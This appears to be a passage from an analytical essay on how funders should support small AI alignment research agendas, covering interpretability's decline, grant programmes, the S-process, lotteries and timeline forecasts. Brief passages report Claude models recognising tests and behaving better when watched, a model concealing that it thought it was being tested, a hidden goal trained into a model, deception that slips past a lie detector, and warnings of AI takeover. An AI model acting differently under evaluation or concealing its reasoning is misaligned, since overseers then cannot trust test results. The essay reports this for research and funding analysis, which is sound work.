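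MIRI turned to policy because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected, and politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected.

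A sound agenda can still be too slow. In 2022 Soares estimated that, at the previous decade's pace, research like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's would take a century to produce the understanding that alignment requires. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away. On those figures, policy work would be the better choice even if every theorem in agent foundations were correct. Soares did think early breakthroughs might shorten that time, or that fifty people might find something that three to six would miss.

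The change still counts against agent foundations to some extent, since MIRI admits that it made little progress compared with what was needed. But MIRI is nearly as pessimistic about the rest of the field, most of which it thinks works on topics unrelated to the core difficulties or assumes those difficulties away. A funder who stopped funding agent foundations on MIRI's authority would have to stop funding most other alignment research too. A funder who thinks MIRI is too pessimistic about the large agendas should at least ask whether it is also too pessimistic about agent foundations.

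In a dissent from the new priorities, published with the update, a colleague at MIRI argued that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could produce theoretical frameworks useful to regulators. Later in 2024, a member of the communications team told the forum user Roko that MIRI was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before".

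### How interpretability lost its place

Expert rankings would be more useful if they lasted. Interpretability is a good test of whether they do, because it was popular, well funded and one of the few mainstream approaches that Soares endorsed. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that researchers were on the right track to understand the inner workings of AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful.

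By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active at once, and the hope is that people can tell what each one means. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the original activity with few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough.

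Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few of these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders did help researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

A simpler method also did well in a more important case. Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model recognised the tests and behaved especially well. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Comparing the model's activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts was the best way to find that signal, and autoencoders did no better.

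Some specialists had seen the weakness earlier. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activity at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually reduced the model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The usual way of reporting results made this loss look small. A funder who looked for critics inside the field could have found this evidence more than a year before Google DeepMind announced its change.

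In December 2026 Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had made a similar shift over the previous year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand a model's mechanisms and now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, and the team's skills have more urgent uses because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigation.

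One newer tool describes a model's internal activity in words without trying to explain every mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to write the description and another to reconstruct the activity from it. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

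New evidence for the ambitious version of interpretability appeared just as it was losing support. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, argues that researchers never needed autoencoders to untangle networks, because most individual neurons are already understandable. He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative responses separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The projects used different models and measures, so it is unclear how much of the change is real. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

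A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports part of the argument by finding that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. In one test, removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's error by only 2.9 percent, according to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The forum writer admired the work but noted that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to the AI companies' unpublished designs. OpenAI seems to take the work seriously. It discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026).

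The standing of a major agenda changed within two years, and well-informed people now disagree about whether it changed too much. A funder who had permanently closed everything ranked below interpretability in 2025 would have relied on a judgement that didn't last. Today's ranking, with practical work on current models near the top, could change just as quickly.

That doesn't make agent foundations or any other small agenda more likely to succeed. The two teams changed their methods but stayed in interpretability, and neither concluded that a lower-ranked agenda had been right. Google DeepMind still regards ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several", and argues only that an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. Arb Research estimated that pragmatic interpretability had 30–60 full-time equivalents in 2025, well below its estimate for reverse engineering,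 so following this advice would have made the field less concentrated.

The researchers also deserve credit for changing their minds when a prediction failed. They could do so because claims in interpretability are about models that already exist. A ranking of theoretical agendas that is too harsh or too generous takes much longer to correct.

In 2022 Soares doubted that interpretability would reach the depth of understanding he thought necessary, and considered its progress consistent with never getting there. That doubt has held up fairly well, but he was pessimistic about nearly every plan, so one correct doubt is weak evidence that he can tell good agendas from bad. By his standard, the turn towards current models probably takes interpretability further from the hard problem, though Google DeepMind sees that turn as the most direct way to help.

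### Signs a funder can check

A funder doesn't need to decide whose account of alignment is right before asking for a stated route to impact, results that outsiders use, and predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Funders should require the same of large agendas.

Researchers describe a route to impact by writing down what they would know if they succeeded, who would use that knowledge, and what a developer would then do differently. Soares asks how much an agenda would help if it achieved all its goals, which is a useful question even for people who reject his view of the problem. For natural abstractions the answer is clear, because a working theory of concepts would help people direct an AI towards the right ones. Since a plausible route is easy to write, this check is better for exposing agendas that don't have one than for finding the good ones.

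Results that other people use are harder to fake. Anthropic's researchers developed the J-lens, a technique for reading which concepts a model is using partway through its processing. Someone then posted an improved version, the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined that improvement with their own and released the code. In a theoretical agenda, the equivalent might be a definition that researchers elsewhere adopt because it helps them prove something. But popularity alone can mislead, as it did with sparse autoencoders. Funders should ask whether users achieved anything they couldn't have achieved with a simpler method, and should expect fewer users when few researchers work on related problems.

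The most informative sign is a prediction that could fail. For example, some interpretability researchers claim that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, which anyone with access to the model can check. Theorists can sometimes make similar predictions. Wentworth wants his claims about how AI systems represent concepts to be testable on many existing systems, and he wants theorems that extend those claims to new systems.

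A test on today's models can stop being relevant without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that would score well but miss strategic deception, because it catches a model only when the model openly admits it is about to lie. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that Google DeepMind never explains how researchers would recognise that a test had stopped tracking their real goal. Google DeepMind does recommend that researchers keep looking for ways their own tests could mislead them. A funder could also pay an outside critic to do this.

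Researchers and funders should agree beforehand whether a failed prediction would count against a method, the agenda behind it, or both. The disappointing classifiers were strong evidence against sparse autoencoders but much weaker evidence against reverse engineering, since the neurons themselves may turn out to be readable. A funder who didn't separate the two might have stopped funding both.

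## Who should pay for minority agendas, and by what methods

How a funder weighs these signs depends partly on what it hopes to gain. An AI company benefits from research that makes its current models more reliable, because it can use the results at once. It benefits much less from a theory that may matter only for systems nobody has built, and once the theory is public, its competitors can use it too. Companies therefore have reason to pay for iterative alignment, while most small theoretical agendas suffer from the free-rider problem and need another funder. Philanthropies don't need a product and can act on one donor's hunch. Governments are usually slower, but their money depends less on how well the AI industry does, and they can bring in reviewers from outside both the companies and the research community.

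### What company money reaches

Companies do give some money to outsiders, mostly for work on current models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Credits help with training a model, but they don't pay a mathematician's salary. Leading developers and philanthropies also set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in late 2023. The projects in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include tests of how well AI agents can hack and whether they could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Such tests are useful for measuring danger, but they aren't research into new ways to align a system.

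OpenAI has also paid for outside research by giving $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that the company wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies. This arrangement suits minority agendas better than credits do, because the money can pay for theory and OpenAI doesn't run the selection. But OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund, and UK AISI also tests AI companies' models, so the institute now has a financial tie to a company it examines.

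### Two British government programmes

The Alignment Project is the broadest recent attempt to fund alignment research outside the usual organisations. When the fund opened in July 2025, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. The fund began with £15 million (about $20 million), more than the roughly $12 million that Coefficient Giving put into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

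UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first funding round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals. Sixty won grants, fewer than one in 13 applicants. The institute puts the total at just over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per grant.

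One winner was LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for its work on Scientist AI, which was already a small, named agenda. In its design, one component proposes hypotheses in ordinary language and another, trained to act as little as possible on goals of its own, checks them. Two other winning projects brought ideas from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces.

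The fund favors some kinds of research over others. Two of the expert advisers listed by UK AISI, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise it for seeking provable guarantees. This suits the learning-theoretic agenda, which the institute helps fund, better than agendas whose researchers can't promise proofs. Bengio is also an adviser. A field this small needs strict rules about conflicts of interest, though his position isn't evidence that LawZero's proposal was weak or that he influenced the award.

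UK AISI's payment terms are harder on very small groups than on universities. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), the institute pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on their milestones, and considers an advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries while it waits for the money, but two researchers without an employer may not be able to.

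Government support can also stop suddenly. UK AISI first promised to open applications for another round in the summer of 2026. It later announced in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Researchers who moved into alignment from another subject because of the first round can't count on a second.

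The British research agency ARIA has instead concentrated on one approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims for AI systems to produce designs and decisions along with evidence that they meet a safety specification, and for mathematical tools to check that evidence. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams with specialists in category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together, and in formal verification, which proves that a program does what its specification requires. Other teams work on how institutions could use the results. Funding many teams on one approach is closer to funding in blocks, which an agenda may need if it can't make progress without a minimum number of researchers. The Alignment Project tried many more ideas but gave most of them enough money for only a few people.

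### The risk of relying on one large philanthropy

When one philanthropy supplies more than half of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Suppose reviewers approve 40 percent of sound minority agendas and 5 percent of unsound ones, like the strict reviewers in the earlier example. With a single funder, 60 percent of sound minority agendas get no funding.

| Who decides | Sound agendas that get money | Unsound agendas that get money |
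|---|---|---|
| One strict funder | 40% | 5% |
| Three strict funders who judge independently | 78% | 14% |
| Three strict funders who follow the same advisers | 40% | 5% |
| One lenient funder | 80% | 30% |

Three strict funders who decide independently find almost as many sound agendas as one lenient funder and support fewer than half as many unsound ones. They lose this advantage if they all ask the same people for advice.

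Coefficient Giving's 2026 account of its grantmaking suggests a reply to this objection, though it doesn't address the objection directly. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so the organisation doesn't have to reach general agreement. Most of its AI teams divide the work by theme, while a separate team plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, which works on theory that the companies have mostly left alone. Resolution will give a small part of that grant to alignment researchers elsewhere, so a different group of people will decide who receives some of the money. Coefficient Giving also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money well.

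This reply is good evidence that Coefficient Giving supports more than the methods the companies prefer. It is weaker evidence that the grantmakers judge proposals independently, since they share an employer and a strategy, and a proposal still needs support from two of them. Fast decisions may also favour people with obvious credentials. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for his institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, mathematics' most famous prize, which a grantmaker can confirm in a minute. The institute could still help the smallest theoretical agendas, which struggle to find people with the right training.

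Most of the other recent grants that Coefficient Giving highlights go to established organisations. It is giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. This is a better fit for someone who wants to build an organisation than for a theorist who wants to keep working with two colleagues.

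Funders with separate budgets may still rely on the same people's judgement. Geoffrey Irving was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project opened. He now leads Resolution, whose founders drew some of its staff from the institute's alignment team. So one small circle of theorists has shaped a large government programme and received the largest philanthropic grant. They may well be right about which theory matters, but a researcher whose work they think unpromising has fewer places to seek funding than the number of funders suggests.

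The funders' wealth may be correlated too. Chen suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (November 2026) that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both have a lot of money tied to AI. The next large donors may be even more exposed. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) ties the next wave of safety philanthropy to the stock-market listings of two AI companies, one of which, Anthropic, has since gone public. One person Chen consulted saw at least a 10 percent chance that the leading companies would lose 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. Another thought such a loss might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI stalled.

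That second point is less convincing for slow theoretical agendas. If AI progress slowed, these agendas would have more time to succeed, but their funders would become poorer. A philanthropy can reduce this risk by setting aside several years of salaries while it is rich.

### How the S-process works

A single donor can get some of the benefits of having many funders by letting people who disagree spend the money separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this for Tallinn with a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round with twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders. The process has five main steps:

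1. For each application, every recommender states how much good one more dollar would do, depending on how many dollars the project already has. In an early version of the software, they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their figures.
3. Tallinn sets similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which determine how much money each of them directs.
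4. The software simulates the recommenders spending that money. In an early round, they took turns giving $1,000 to whichever project they valued most at that point, counting what the others had already given.
5. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

Suppose three recommenders, A, B and C, each direct $100,000. Every project could use up to $200,000. The first dollar a project receives has the value shown in the table, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $200,000.

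| Project | First dollar's value to A | To B | To C | Average | Grant under the S-process | Grant if the pooled money followed the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | $100,000 | $64,000 |
| Interpretability tool | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 | $100,000 | $64,000 |
| Test for deception | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | $100,000 | $64,000 |
| Introductory course | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | $0 | $109,000 |

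Recommender A keeps giving to the theory as long as A values the next dollar there more than the first dollar for the course. After $100,000, another dollar for the theory is worth 5 to A, the same as a dollar for the course, but A has run out of money. B and C also spend their budgets on their favourites, so the course gets nothing even though it has the highest average. If Tallinn trusted A enough to double A's budget, A would give $133,000 to the theory and $67,000 to the course.

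The S-process works as a champion rule and also removes a reason to exaggerate. When a panel averages its scores, a recommender can gain influence by multiplying every figure by ten. This has no effect under the S-process, because the software compares each recommender's figures only with that recommender's other figures.

Applicants can still exploit the curves. If recommenders assume that the value of additional funding falls steadily to zero at the amount a project requests, then after the first $50,000 it has fallen by half for a project that requested $100,000, but by only 5 percent for one that requested $1 million. A small group that honestly asks for two salaries may therefore do worse than one that describes grand plans, unless the recommenders correct for this.

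### What the separate tracks funded

In 2024 the fund divided its recommenders into a main track of six people and two specialised tracks, called Freedom and Fairness, of three people each. It also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves. The round distributed $19.86 million, but the simulated recommender directed only $1.69 million of it. The tracks differed in their results for five research groups with unusual approaches.

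| Group | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $343,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Topos Institute | $0 | $213,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Eisenstat Research Directions | $0 | $103,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Simplex | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $69,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $52,000 |

The first three would have received nothing if the fund had allocated all its money by the average. Simplex and the complex systems group got most of their support from the average, which suggests that several people liked them mildly and few loved them. Splitting the money between the two methods therefore helped different kinds of project. Of about 80 organisations on the fund's list, at least 36 got money from one track alone and none from the average.

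A track contains several people, so these figures don't prove that each group had a single champion. They also don't show that the champions were right. The best test of the rule would be to compare the later achievements of projects that had one strong supporter with those of projects that many people mildly liked, but the fund hasn't done this.

The greatest weakness of a champion rule is that one person's mistake is enough to fund something harmful. If twelve recommenders each had an independent 3 percent chance of wrongly backing a dangerous project, the chance that at least one would is 31 percent. In the example above, B's zero for the theory could mean "useless" or "dangerous", and the software would treat both the same. A funder can reduce this risk by letting one evaluator overrule the others about whether an agenda is promising, but not about whether it is safe.

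### Fast grants and shared funders

A small group can run out of money while it waits for the next funding round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore gives about 20 volunteers, called speculation grantors, their own budgets to make quick grants at any time of year. Together they had about $10 million when the fund publicised the scheme, up from $4 million at the start. A grantor's budget grows if their grants do well in a later evaluation. In 2024 a speculation grant also guaranteed that the recommenders in all three tracks would consider the project, so a single grantor could bring an unfamiliar agenda to their attention.

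Speculation grantors and recommenders sometimes disagreed sharply. A laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and moral theory got a speculation grant of $480,000. The recommenders later valued it at only $32,000, but by then the laboratory had the money. That disagreement accounts for more than half of the $850,000 that speculation grantors gave out beyond what the recommenders would have given. It could mean the grantor was careless or the recommenders didn't understand the work.

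A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of the scheme warned that its rewards could encourage harmful grants. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of great success and a larger chance of doing serious harm. If a bad outcome can't reduce a grantor's budget below what it would have been without the grant, the grantor gains by backing the project even if it does more harm than good on average. A funder could correct this by cutting grantors' future budgets when their grants do harm.

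Lightcone Commons, a new platform from the team that helped build the S-process software, applies similar ideas to several donors at once. Donors often wait for someone else to fund a project to save their own money for other things. On the platform, donors who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their total giving in that round. For a $100,000 grant, a donor giving $8 million in total would pay $80,000 and one giving $2 million would pay $20,000. Evaluators can recommend any organisation on their own, even one that hasn't applied, and earn 2 percent of the money that donors let them direct.

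Paying evaluators could ease the shortage of people with time to understand small agendas. But evaluators' income depends on attracting donors, so one with unusual tastes may earn less than one who recommends what donors already like.

### Lotteries and long fellowships

Competitions waste a lot of research time. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) imagines a fellowship that pays one year's salary and attracts 300 applicants, who each spend a day applying. Together they spend more working days applying than the winner will spend on research. The Alignment Project's first round was much less wasteful. If each of the 800 applicants spent three days on the first form, and each of the 101 shortlisted teams spent another ten, they used about 15 working years. At £150,000 a year per researcher, the awards paid for about 180 working years of research.

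A partial lottery would save some of that effort. Reviewers reject proposals with clear faults and draw the winners at random from the rest. This makes most sense when reviewers can recognise a bad proposal but can't rank the good ones, which is often true of theoretical alignment research. Reviewers' prejudices also can't affect the draw. If UK AISI had drawn 60 winners from its shortlist of 101, an agenda with two proposals on the list would have had an 84 percent chance of winning at least one grant.

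But a lottery is a poor way to build or keep a group. If four teams on one agenda each needed the other three, the chance that all four would win would be only 12 percent. An agenda that had to win at the same odds every year would have a 7 percent chance of lasting five years. Funders who use lotteries should therefore choose among whole agendas, not single projects, and decide renewals another way.

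A long fellowship pays a promising person for perhaps five years with few conditions. At the illustrative $300,000 a year, 20 fellowships would cost $30 million. They suit agendas that depend on one or two people and take years to produce results. Biologists with long, flexible support eventually wrote more highly cited papers. But funders have to judge people well, and a mistake costs $1.5 million rather than one year's grant. Fellows are also free to change topics, which is good for research but means that a fellowship may not keep an agenda alive. Someone funded to work on natural abstractions could be working on something else by the third year.

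Some programmes start with small grants and then make a few large ones. The Laude Institute, launched by a technology investor and partly funded by the US government, plans to give eight teams $250,000 each, then have them compete after six months for $10 million over several years. Bak-Coleman compares this to a start-up programme and objects that Laude's topics favour research that industry wants. Six months is also very short for theoretical work. If a sound agenda has a 20 percent chance of a convincing first result each year, it has about an 11 percent chance in six months, so the competition would mostly reward whoever gave the best presentation.

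A funder of minority agendas could first use a lottery to give newcomers a year to explore, since almost nothing is known about them. After that, it could give a five-year fellowship to anyone who had convinced at least one knowledgeable evaluator.

### Attempts to create new agendas

All of these methods assume that people with unusual ideas already exist and need money. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran a three-month programme called Refine to produce such people. Refine's founder, Adam Shimi, wanted researchers who would develop radically different agendas of their own, like Wentworth's, Kosoy's or Byrnes's. The five participants studied the history and philosophy of science for two weeks, then spent ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism and writing. Shimi advised all of them as a generalist, because a specialist might have drawn them into an existing agenda.

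In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi judged that none of the five participants had met the programme's goal. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found an opportunity to help build the field, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. Shimi thought the programme had other benefits. The participants published around 25 posts on a specialist forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

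Shimi blamed the programme's design more than the participants. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups that people in effective altruism and related circles already used, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. It hadn't selected strongly enough for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes, tolerate the hardships of independent work and start on alignment immediately. The programme also spent too little time early on studying existing research and finding holes in people's models of the problem.

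Shimi then began to doubt the goal itself, because training people to invent new agendas leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. Shimi thought this could be sensible if there were plenty of time, or for someone with no plan of their own. But Shimi had a plan, and other programmes had begun to train theorists, so Conjecture ran no second group.

Refine is weak evidence that such programmes can't work. Even if each participant had a one-in-five chance of founding a new agenda, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. Shimi also counted new agendas only a few weeks after the programme ended. One of the five, Gietelink Oldenziel, later helped organise the ILIAD conference, which wasn't a new agenda but gave researchers working on several small ones a place to meet.

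PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a summer fellowship that ran the same year, recruited people who already thought differently. It paired 20 fellows with 14 experienced alignment researchers for 12 weeks. The fellows included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and complex systems research, three biologists and two economists. Each received $3,000 a month, so stipends for the whole group cost less than one researcher paid $300,000 a year, though travel, retreats and staff cost extra.

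The PIBBSS organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 participants had made interesting progress on promising research. They thought the programme had made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. Of ten mentors who answered a survey, eight considered it at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. These are the organisers' and mentors' opinions, and "interesting progress" is much easier to achieve than a radically different agenda, so the results don't show that PIBBSS did better than Refine.

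PIBBSS had trouble getting fellows to write up their work within the summer. The organisers suspected that academics were saving ideas for formal papers when a quick forum post would have brought criticism sooner. The programme also attracted few political or legal theorists, and many fellows lacked the technical background, so they struggled to connect biological ideas to the training of modern models. Even so, it is easier to recruit someone who has spent ten years studying evolution or the brain than to train a newcomer to think originally in three months. Funders who want approaches with different weaknesses should probably look in other disciplines first.

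AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, used its own profits to look for alignment ideas that others had neglected, and invited outsiders to suggest more. Its original list of ten included studying how the brain produces empathy, using brain-computer interfaces to make alignment researchers more capable, and lobbying governments to fund alignment. A company with steady income from other work can explore such ideas without first convincing a grant panel.

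AE Studio, a company, calls one of its ideas self-other overlap. It trains a model so that its internal activity is similar when it reasons about itself and about others, because research links a similar overlap in people's brains to kindness and cooperation. A grants programme run by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, helped pay for the work. The researchers were encouraged by their early results but acknowledge that they haven't shown that the change in behaviour carries over reliably to new situations.

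Another project is closer to mainstream interpretability. Researchers can push a model off its subject by altering its internal activity, a technique called activation steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that one large open model sometimes broke off and returned to the original question while the steering continued. They used sparse autoencoders to identify 26 internal features linked to this behaviour, and switching those features off reduced the self-corrections by 25 percent. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper, and AE Studio is continuing the research with a grant from the Alignment Project.

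The steering project could win over conference reviewers and a government panel partly because it used familiar tools and a familiar kind of model. Stranger ideas, such as enhancing researchers' brains, can't offer such evidence early on, so they will probably depend for longer on AE Studio's profits or on a donor willing to trust a single advocate.

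## Short deadlines and research done by AI

Donors can wait years to see whether a strange idea works only if advanced AI is also years away. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters concluded that it may arrive much sooner. Meanwhile, AI systems have begun to do alignment research, so an agenda may need less time and fewer people than it used to.

### An agenda that finishes too late

An agenda that needs ten more years to produce anything a developer can use will contribute nothing, however good its ideas are, if AI systems too powerful to correct arrive in three. Its researchers would have done more good working on something that could be ready in time.

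Paul Christiano's recent warnings make this argument urgent. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

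Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive cover a range of dates, so even a slow agenda has some chance of finishing first. The table uses the earlier example of 100 researchers and two approaches with limits of 50 and 10 percent. The assumptions are that the weaker approach needs exactly ten years, that the stronger one is ready whenever it is needed, and that advanced AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does.

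| Yearly chance that advanced AI arrives | Chance that ten years pass first | Best split (stronger / weaker) | Gain from dividing the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 66 / 34 | 6.7 points |
| 5% | 60% | 71 / 29 | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 35% | 77 / 23 | 1.7 points |
| 20% | 11% | 88 / 12 | 0.2 points |
| 33% | 2% | 100 / 0 | none |

If advanced AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, the odds that it arrives within three years are roughly even, and working on the weaker approach as a hedge is nearly worthless. If Christiano's estimate of one in three applied every year, nobody should work on that approach. But he gave that estimate only for the coming year, and only if developers don't slow down.

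The argument counts against slow agendas, whatever their size. It would rule out a 200-person agenda that needs ten years, but not a three-person agenda that could deliver in two. According to Patel, Christiano himself thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, which is also a reason to have several approaches.

### How far to trust the forecasts

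Much of the alarm in November came from one study. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 percent of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

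The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied on METR's study more than on any other evidence when it changed its forecast. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that an AI good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected the fastest progress had given even odds of such an AI arriving before 2029. Because the forecast changed so much in that time, it could change again, in either direction.

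In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli makes the economist's objection to these forecasts, that faster AI research isn't the same as superintelligence. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still need data from the outside world to master other work, and METR didn't study that step. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI labour does. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. From this, Tadepalli calculates that the models make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast.

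Uncertainty about timelines doesn't justify assuming the later date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and most AI experts had expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when events take longer. This supports limiting slow agendas to a share of funding that reflects the chance of a late arrival.

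People might also secure a delay in AI development. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would be more useful if researchers already had promising work to continue during it. But a short pause would only slightly improve a slow agenda's chance of finishing in time. If advanced AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, a one-year pause raises a ten-year agenda's chance from 11 to 13 percent, and a five-year pause raises it to 33 percent.

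The remaining reply is that AI systems could finish research that people have started. Patel describes Christiano as hoping that these systems will work out how to align superintelligence while they rapidly improve one another. They would have to speed up research 3.3 times to fit ten years of work into three. At Tadepalli's figure of 1.3 times, the work would still take almost eight years. At seven times, which Tadepalli once used but now finds implausible, it would take less than a year and a half. The same systems also speed up work on AI capabilities, so an agenda gains time only if they speed up its research more than they speed up capabilities work.

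### What AI systems already do in alignment research

Anthropic's Claude models have already outperformed human researchers on some alignment problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its supervisor. A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. If those accuracies are 60 and 80 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 75 percent scores 0.75.

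Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings for five days, and reached 0.97. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

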